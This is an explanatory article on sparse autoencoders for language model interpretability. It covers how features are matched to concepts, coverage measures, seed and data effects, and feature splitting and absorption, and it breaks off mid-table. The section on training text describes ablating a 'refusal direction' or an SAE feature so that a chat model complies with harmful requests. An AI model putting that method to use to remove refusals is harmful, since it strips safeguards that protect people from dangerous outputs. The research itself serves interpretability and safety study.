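# When no sparse autoencoder feature matches a concept: coverage, substitute features and what they show

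## Features, concepts and what counts as a match

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Many features correspond to things a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code, so a trained SAE can seem to list what the model represents.

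Researchers don't choose which features a sparse autoencoder learns. Someone who wants to study deception, or a particular London borough, may search millions of features and find none for it, or find several that are close. Researchers often then use the closest one. How safe that is depends on what "close" means, because a feature can be close to a concept in one respect but not in another.

### Activations, directions and the autoencoder

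A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, for each token. This list, called the activation, is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number.

SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that the concept's presence shifts the activation along that direction. Early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", suggesting that both pairs differ along a shared gender direction. The superposition hypothesis explains how a network could represent more concepts than it has neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a far larger number of almost perpendicular directions, and the network can use these to represent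 concepts. Single neurons then respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead.

The hypothesis holds only in part. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a concept represented like this has no single direction to find.

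An SAE learns its directions from activations alone. The standard formulas appear in the work of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation, $\mathbf{e}_i$ for the encoder direction of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ for its decoder direction. The encoder computes a number for each feature:

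$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

The product $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ measures how far the activation points along the feature's encoder direction. The bias $c_i$ sets how far it must point before the feature responds, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. A feature "fires" when $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

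$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{d}_0 + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

It starts from a fixed vector $\mathbf{d}_0$, and each of the $F$ features adds its own decoder direction, scaled by how strongly it fires. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over all } \mathbf{x} \text{ of } \Big( \|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{d}_i\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) \Big)$$

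The left-hand term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder vector because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. Some later designs, called Top-K SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations on each token.

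Researchers call an autoencoder's full set of features its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals. The training loss does not refer to any concept, so a feature for deception will emerge only if it helps to rebuild activations using few active features.

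### Concept, feature and label

In *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that may or may not be present in an input. The researcher specifies the concept, in words or by sorting examples, and it does not depend on the SAE. They define a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, which in an SAE is the activation of a single learned unit. They use "interpretable feature" only when that value tracks whether one concept is present.

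Other work uses "feature" more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits among the things that interpretability researchers call features. The definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, requires a feature associated with a concept to both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. An SAE unit can do neither, so "feature" below means only the learned unit.

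A label is distinct from both the feature and the concept, though people easily confuse them. Dictionaries are too large to read by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes the usual procedure. The labelling model receives texts on which the feature fires and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations becomes the label's score. The label is therefore a guess about the feature, based mainly on texts where the feature fires.

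It is harder to find texts where a feature should fire but does not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to a feature's firing examples, then counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored 0.9 or better, 82 (6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The passages do not seem to be the cause, since human judges rated 79 per cent of the missed ones "indistinguishable" from the firing examples, against 83 per cent for genuine firing examples. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature such as "algebra" fires in place of a general one such as "math". The 6 per cent failure rate is modest, but Tian and colleagues had to discard rare features and those that need long stretches of context, which left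 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. The discarded features are likely to include those a researcher would want for an unusual concept.

### Does the feature fire on the concept?

A feature can match a concept in three ways. It matches in firing if it fires when the concept is present and not otherwise. It matches in direction if its direction is the one the model uses for the concept. It matches in effect if changing the feature changes the related behaviour. Lee and colleagues report a similar division in earlier work by Park and others, who asked whether all examples of a concept share a subspace, whether a linear classifier can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it.

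Firing is the easiest to measure, provided someone has sorted the examples. In an invented case, 200 of 10,000 passages contain the concept, and a feature fires on 150 of the 10,000.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Feature does not fire | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present, here 120 out of 150, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires, here 120 out of 200, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, here about 0.69, and it is high only when both are high. Accuracy would be misleading because a feature that never fired would be correct on 98 per cent of passages, almost as many as the 98.9 per cent for this feature.

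AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed from activation strengths, so it needs no firing threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen passage without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If one records only whether the invented feature fires, its AUROC is about 0.80. A second feature might fire on 180 of the 200 passages with the concept and 490 of the 9,800 without it. Its AUROC would be higher, at about 0.93, but its precision would be only 0.27 and its F1 0.41. When a concept is rare, a feature can have a high AUROC even if most of the passages it fires on lack the concept.

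Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures by corrupting the concept's labels and checking whether the score dropped. F1 passed, as did four others, among them correlation and intersection over union; AUROC failed, and so did precision and recall taken singly. Their toy case shows why. A "pets" unit fires on two dogs and a cat, and stays at zero for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Measured against the concept "animal" its precision is perfect and its recall 0.5; against "dog" its recall is perfect and its precision 0.67. Either number alone would let a wrong concept through. (Oikarinen and colleagues attach the names precision and recall the other way round, because they treat the description as the predictor and the unit as the thing to predict. Readers who compare papers need to check.)

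### Covering and isolating a concept

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same distinction in terms of sets and uses it to define what it means for an SAE to have learned a concept. A concept is a set $C$ of inputs, and a feature is the set $N$ of inputs on which it fires. The feature detects, or covers, the concept if $N$ contains all of $C$ apart from cases of zero probability, that is, if $\mu(C \setminus N) = 0$, where $\mu$ is the probability of drawing an input from the given set. It separates, or isolates, the concept if it also fires on nothing outside $C$. Covering therefore means a recall of 1, and isolating means that recall and precision are both 1. The definitions also apply to a group of features, with $N$ as the set of inputs on which every feature in the group fires.

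A feature that fired on everything would cover every concept without isolating any. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a feature falls short of isolating a concept as $\mu(C \,\Delta\, N)$, the probability that an input belongs to exactly one of the two sets. For the invented feature above, that is 80 misses plus 30 false alarms in 10,000, or 0.011. Whether that is a good score depends on how rare the concept is, since a feature that never fired would score 0.02.

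Trained dictionaries often come close to covering a concept without isolating it. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a clearly defined concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter they picked the most selective feature that fired on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. The set of tokens the feature fired on roughly equalled the letter's set in only 5 per cent of SAE-letter pairs. The feature for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and such features favoured tokens with the letter in second place, so they were closer to representing "this letter somewhere near the start". Spelling gives a researcher an undisputed $C$, whereas people will disagree about which passages belong in the set for deception even before they consider any feature.

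### Direction and effect

A match in direction sounds like a simple question of whether two arrows line up, but there are two arrows per concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation as a sum $\sum_j z_j \mathbf{a}_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ and $\mathbf{a}_j$ the vector that represents it. Reading concept $i$ back out takes a probe vector $\mathbf{b}_i$, and the reading comes to

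$$\langle \mathbf{b}_i, \mathbf{x} \rangle = \sum_j z_j \langle \mathbf{b}_i, \mathbf{a}_j \rangle$$

The probe $\mathbf{b}_i$ reads a concept cleanly if its inner product with the concept's vector, $\langle \mathbf{b}_i, \mathbf{a}_i \rangle$, is 1 and its inner product with every other concept's vector is near 0. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ and $\mathbf{a}_i$ can differ. In one illustration, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" have a positive inner product, but the "cat" probe still reads perfectly because it is orthogonal to the "happy" vector. In an SAE the encoder reads and the decoder writes, so anyone claiming that a feature "points the same way" as a concept has to specify which of the feature's two vectors they are comparing, and with what. In a real model the true $\mathbf{a}_i$ is also unknown, and researchers must estimate it from examples.

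Even when the true direction is known, a feature's agreement with it does not establish that the feature has a causal role in the model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audits SAEs against known ground-truth features. One SAE achieved a recovery precision of 1.00, but the paper still classes that result as "a correlational claim". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states that a causal claim requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change in the model.

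Templeton and colleagues tested both the firing and the effect of a feature they took to represent errors in code. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. They regarded these results as evidence about firing only, so they also changed the feature's activation and observed the output. When they set it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that working code would have given. The feature matched the concept in both firing and effect, although they suspected that many other features represent other kinds of error, which would put its recall well below 1.

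Some features fire on a concept's tokens but don't make the model produce them when boosted, and others do the reverse. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores each feature using a list of the tokens its decoder direction promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top firing tokens that are on the list, and the output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the feature is boosted. One Gemma 2 feature that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". Another, whose list contains forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features rarely scored high on both. Because both scores depend on lists of tokens, they suit a concept like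 "hair" better than one with no vocabulary of its own.

A feature's label can describe when the feature fires and still be a poor guide to what it causes. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) boosted features that had been labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activated them most strongly. Boosting them shifted Qwen3-1.7B to a contemplative voice and Gemma-2-2B to a collective "we".

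The broadest evidence comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts per test setting. The concepts came from the labels of an existing SAE collection, so each already had a feature that supposedly matched it. Those features had an average AUROC of 0.695. When the researchers chose features using labelled examples instead, the average rose to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a feature with a different label whose firing matched the concept better. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, which means changing the model's output by adding a feature's direction. The average steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157, out of a maximum of 2.

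### Proxy features

A proxy feature is one that a researcher uses to stand for a concept it matches only in part, in any of the three senses. The field has no settled name for this practice. Whether a feature is a proxy depends on how it is used. The invented feature with a recall of 0.60 may be good enough for collecting examples of a concept, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the concept is absent from a text.

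A researcher who finds no matching feature can accept a proxy, combine several features, or train a new dictionary or a single new feature. They can also skip the SAE and build a detector or steering vector from labelled examples, for instance with a linear probe. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs work best when the researcher cannot name the concept in advance, and that the well-known negative results come from tasks where the concept was fixed beforehand. A researcher looking for a missing feature has, by definition, already fixed the concept. Supervised methods require a stated concept and examples of it, but Wu and colleagues point out that researchers can add a new concept to these methods without retraining everything else.

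## How many concepts a dictionary covers

Coverage is the share of concepts on a given list that have a matching feature in the dictionary. It depends on the list, since common concepts are more likely to have features than rare ones. It also depends on the test for a match, since a feature that passes a loose test may fail a strict one. Two researchers can therefore correctly report very different coverage for the same dictionary.

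### Looking for London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues made an early attempt to measure coverage in a large language model as part of their 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They wanted to know, for instance, whether the model had a feature for every major world city. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features fired on the last token. They took the five strongest and had Sonnet explain what each one fires on. A human rater then judged whether an explanation named the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of the feature. "Mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not qualify, but the same explanation with "especially" in place of "such as" barely qualified.

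Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest, with 34 million features, left many out. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had extracted.

The 60 per cent figure is rough and could be too high or too low. It could be too high because a feature had to fire on only one prompt to count, and nobody measured its precision or its recall on other mentions of the borough. It could be too low because the test would have missed a borough feature that came sixth on the token or had a poor explanation. The AxBench results showed that poor explanations are common enough to matter.

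### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues also examined which concepts get features. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the word with a space on either side, which overcounts a few words, such as "lead". Elements that appeared frequently in that text almost always had a feature, but those that appeared rarely or not at all did not.

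The relationship was regular enough to give a rule. Write $p$ for the concept's frequency per token and $n$ for the number of live features. Live features are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens; the rest are dead. A concept becomes more than 50 per cent likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below

$$p = \frac{1}{n}$$

When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the curves for their three dictionaries nearly coincided. The rule counts only live features because a large share of the features in a big dictionary can be dead.

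| Dictionary | Dead features | Live features | $1/n$, in occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 970 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 370 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | about 85 |

For a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, $p = 10^{-9}$ and $n = 10^9$, so a researcher should expect to need about a billion live features before one of them represents that concept alone. That is 85 times as many live features as the largest dictionary had. If 65 per cent of features were still dead, the full dictionary would have nearly 3 billion features.

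The training data would also have to grow, in proportion to the number of features if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it. Training compute scales with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so increasing both 85-fold would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute. Better training methods could reduce the share of dead features but would not remove most of that increase.

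The researchers derived the rule from concepts whose frequency they could estimate by searching for a word. No single word tracks how often deception appears, so nobody can apply the formula to it with much confidence. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Sonnet's, so the researchers could not tell whether a rare concept lacks a feature because it appeared too seldom in the SAEs' training text or because it appeared too seldom in Sonnet's.

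A concept without its own feature may still be present in the rebuilt activation. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Anyone who tests features one at a time will record New York City as missing.

### Replacing the human judge

Where labels exist, labelled data can replace a judge who reads explanations. Board games provide such labels because the position of every piece is known after every move. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used them to define two scores. Its coverage score reaches 1 only if every property of the board has some feature that classifies it perfectly. Its board reconstruction score measures how well the features together recover the whole board, so combinations of features count too. Researchers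 now use these scores mainly to compare SAE designs on small models. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of rule violations in a model trained on the game Othello, averages them with two measures of reconstruction to choose its SAE settings.

Satellite maps provide labels on a much larger scale. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on vectors that describe the Earth's land surface. One of their sources, AlphaEarth, represents each 10-metre pixel by 64 numbers. Published maps assign the same pixels to classes such as cropland or wetland, and 159 of these classes were common enough to score. For each feature $j$ and class $c$, the researchers computed the AUROC of the feature's activation $f_j$, then took the larger of that value and one minus it. A feature that marks a class by staying silent on it therefore counts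 as well. They call the number of classes that some feature detects the unique coverage:

$$\mathrm{UCov}_\tau = \left|\left\{\, c : \max_j \mathrm{AUROC}^{\pm}(f_j; c) \ge \tau \,\right\}\right|$$

This measure counts the classes whose best feature reaches the threshold $\tau$. Benson and colleagues applied the same count to the original 64 numbers and to their principal components (PCA), which are the same data on rotated axes. They also scored two controls with random dictionaries, one in which they trained only the encoder and one in which they trained nothing.

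| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 153 | 143 |
| Raw embedding | 151 | 147 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU SAE | 111 | 87 |
| Random dictionary, trained encoder | 129 | 110 |
| Random dictionary, no training | 120 | 88 |

BatchTopK is a Top-K design that limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the input from its first features alone, which tends to place general concepts in those features.

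The raw embedding covers more classes than any of the SAEs, even though its numbers are hard to interpret. Each number varies across all pixels, so it can carry a weak signal about many classes at once. An SAE feature is zero on most pixels. Suppose that it fires on a share $r$ of a class's pixels and nowhere else. A random pixel from the class then beats a random pixel from outside with probability $r$ and ties with it otherwise, so

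$$\mathrm{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r)$$

An AUROC of 0.60 requires $r = 0.2$, so a class can count as covered even when its best feature misses four fifths of its pixels. Many SAE features fire too rarely to reach even $r = 0.2$.

The ranking changes if each feature gets credit only for the class it matches best. The raw embedding has 64 numbers, so it could cover at most 64 of the 159 classes. An SAE with 1,024 features does not have this limit and would rank higher. Benson and colleagues reject this rule for comparing representations because the SAE's advantage disappears once every feature can count for several classes. However, the rule may suit a researcher who wants a feature devoted to one concept. When Benson and colleagues picked the most specific match for each of 13 broad groups of classes, the SAE features matched only their own group, while the raw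 numbers matched a median of eight groups. The raw numbers were still better detectors, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 against 0.75.

The random controls give reason to distrust high coverage figures in general. An untrained dictionary covered 120 classes at the 0.60 threshold, more than the trained ReLU SAE and only 20 fewer than BatchTopK. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise. Satellite pixels are also very different from language, but the threshold works the same way for any SAE.

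Under another definition of coverage, random dictionaries score far higher than trained ones. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, studied image models and took their concepts from a second network that learns directions from human labels. They measured how much of each concept direction a sum of SAE decoder directions can rebuild, using only positive weights. For the vision model DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs, a trained SAE scored 0.01 and a random one 0.87. Random directions point every way, so some combination of them comes close to almost any target. However, a linear map from the trained SAE's activations predicted 77% of the variance in the concept scores, compared with 27% for the random SAE. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage should not be interpreted on its own.

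### Tests with a known answer

All these tests depend on a list of concepts that people drew up. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the ideal dictionary as one whose features match concepts one to one, and they make completeness one of five criteria for a good SAE. But nobody can list every concept in a language model, so they use reconstruction accuracy as a proxy for completeness.

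Researchers can check that stand-in with synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is a weighted sum of the directions that are "on", 34 on average. Some directions are common and many are rare. Some tend to occur together, and many form trees in which a specific concept can be on only when its parent is, as "dog" implies "animal". The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 features on these activations and compared the learned features with the known directions.

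The comparison requires a way to pair features with directions. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In this invented case, the entries are cosine similarities, which equal 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

| | True direction 1 | True direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

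Pairing A with its nearest direction leaves B with direction 2, for a total of 1.00. Pairing A with direction 2 and B with direction 1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses that. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average similarity of the chosen pairs, here 0.825. With $F$ features, $T$ true directions $\mathbf{a}_j$ and decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, all of length 1, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(F, T)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} |\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{a}_j|$$

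A second score, uniqueness, matches each feature to its nearest direction and measures how many different directions are matched. In the invented case, both features match direction 1, so uniqueness is 0.5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compute an F1 score for each feature by comparing when it fires with when its nearest direction is actually on, and they report the average over all features.

None of the three scores strictly measures coverage, the share of directions that have a feature. The MCC divides by the number of features or the number of directions, whichever is smaller, so 4,096 features could reach a perfect score while 12,288 of the 16,384 directions had none. F1 averages over the features, so it also ignores directions without one. Coverage could not exceed 25 per cent in this set-up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately used fewer features than directions because SAEs for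 real language models also have fewer features than there are concepts to represent.

Even the features the SAEs learned were imperfect detectors. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common directions averaged 0.974. The conditions favoured the SAEs because every concept in the data was a direction. An SAE that falls short here is unlikely to do better on a language model, where some concepts are not directions.

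The results are also evidence against using reconstruction accuracy to measure completeness. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations more accurately than any other design but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When the researchers packed the directions more tightly, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but matched the true directions even less well. They seem to use chance overlaps between directions, which improves reconstruction without recovering any concept.

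The number of features that may fire at once also affects coverage. Allowing more raised recall and lowered precision, so researchers who require high precision will prefer different SAEs from those who require high recall, and the two groups will report different coverage for the same SAE.

### The model or the training run

A feature may be missing because of chance in one training run, although researchers usually treat its absence as a fact about the model or the concept. An SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. To test how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features across the two SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if matching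 by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

By this test, two SAEs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared only 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. Larger SAEs of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight, and this proportion fell only slowly as they added seeds.

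Many of these unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in another SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, fired on fragments of longer words. A researcher interested in legal citations would have found a good feature in the first SAE, but might have concluded from the second that the model had no such feature.

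Paulo and Belrose found that two runs agreed less when the dictionary was larger and more when training was longer. ReLU SAEs also agreed more than Top-K ones, and earlier work had reported more than 90 per cent agreement for small ReLU SAEs of GPT-2. The effect of size is a problem for filling gaps with a bigger dictionary, because the extra features are also the ones most likely to depend on the seed.

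Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in another run. The average was about 0.75. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. This average is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent for Pythia, because they used a different model and dictionaries half the size, and compared only decoder directions.

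The features that failed to recur were mostly minor. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and their explanations more often described fragments of words than meanings. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four for every stable feature to offset the difference in frequency. But the harm was averaged over ordinary text, so a feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour could matter a great deal and barely change the average.

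Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differ. The runs seem to capture the same information but divide it differently among features. If so, a concept that has its own feature in one dictionary may be spread over several in another, and a test for a single matching feature will count the concept as covered only in the first.

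The amount of training data has a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same test for shared features as Paulo and Belrose. For a BatchTopK SAE of Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features were shared after 5 million tokens, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction with these smaller samples was already close to the reference's.

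A looser test would have hidden most of this difference. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder directions agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of features, but many of those partners were poor matches. In one pair from a ReLU SAE, with a similarity of around 0.5, one feature fired on medical topics such as cancer and the other fired on mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues chose the single best feature for each concept on a benchmark list and measured how accurately it detected the concept. On this test, the SAEs trained on little data still did almost as well as the reference. In one ReLU configuration, accuracy was 0.76 after 5 million tokens and 0.81 after 500 million. Coverage of a list can therefore be fairly stable even when the features that match its concepts change. This result may not extend to rare concepts, because benchmark lists need plenty of labelled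 examples and so probably favour common ones.

It is unclear whether a second run would miss the same 40 per cent of London boroughs, because Templeton and colleagues trained only one dictionary of each size. If each run missed boroughs at random, two runs together would cover 84 per cent of them ($1 - 0.4^2$). If the missing boroughs were the rarest, a second run would add almost nothing. The frequency rule suggests that the rarest are missed, while the evidence on seeds suggests that the misses are random. A researcher who lacks a feature can find out which applies by training the same SAE again with a new seed.

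## Why a concept may have no feature of its own

If a concept has no feature across repeated training runs, the cause is systematic rather than random. The concept may be rare in the SAE's training text, or the dictionary may divide the same information into different concepts than the researcher does. The model may also represent the concept in a form that no single feature can match, or not represent it at all. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

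### The training text hardly contains the concept

Arditi and others found a direction in activation space whose removal makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A researcher computes this "refusal direction" by averaging the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average for harmless ones. No SAE is involved, so the direction provides an independent test of whether an SAE has learned the concept.

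Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, applied this test to two SAEs of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features and the same settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots. The researchers passed the harmful and harmless instructions through each SAE and recomputed the refusal direction from the rebuilt activations. The chat SAE's version was much closer to the original. They also rebuilt the direction from only a few features, and needed more than 32 features of the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature of the chat SAE.

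The Pile SAE's closest feature fired on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". It seemed to represent mentions of harm, which makes it a proxy for refusal. The chat SAE's closest feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Kissane and colleagues removed each feature's decoder direction from the model and gave it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat feature bypassed refusals more often than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

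They explain this by the frequency rule. Text about harm is common on the web, but instructions to help with it are rare, so a feature for them would do little to reduce the training loss. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained with chat text on the base model, which has had no chat training, rebuilt the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE did. The usual quality measures barely reflected the gap. On chat text, the Pile SAE accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 81 per cent for the chat SAE. The study covers one small model with one SAE per combination of text and model, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both SAEs trained on chat text rebuilt the direction better than the Pile SAE.

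### The concept is divided among narrower features

Feature splitting occurs when several specific features in a larger dictionary replace a general feature in a smaller one. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday feature in a GPT-2 small SAE with a dictionary of 768 features, and separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on in one with 49,152. The direction of the single weekday feature was roughly the average of the separate features' directions.

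Splitting a concept across several features may do little harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE of Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Anyone who wants "starts with L" can use both. To detect such splits, they trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only $k$ features. If adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of the split. A second feature raised the score sharply for L but barely for N.

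Features can also join concepts together, which is called composition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but with nine features, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine once the dictionary has room for them. As with splitting, "blue" then has no feature of its own, only "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle".

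Splitting may be unavoidable when concepts form a hierarchy, as "dog" and "animal" do. The theoretical study *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies".

### A narrower feature absorbs part of the concept

Hierarchies also cause feature absorption, in which the general feature remains but fails to fire on some inputs where its concept applies. For example, if the model represents "starts with E" and "elephant" by perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$, then, ignoring everything else the words mean, its activation is $\mathbf{a}_1$ on "egg" and $\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$ on "elephant".

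The obvious dictionary has one feature for each concept, and both fire on "elephant". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues compare it with a family of alternatives, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$\mathbf{e}_1 = \mathbf{a}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{a}_2, \qquad \mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{a}_1, \qquad \mathbf{e}_2 = \mathbf{a}_2, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{a}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{a}_1$$

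At $\delta = 0$ this is the obvious dictionary. As $\delta$ grows, the "starts with E" feature activates less on "elephant", and the "elephant" feature's decoder direction supplies the missing part of $\mathbf{a}_1$.

| Input | Activation | "Starts with E" feature | "Elephant" feature | Rebuilt activation |
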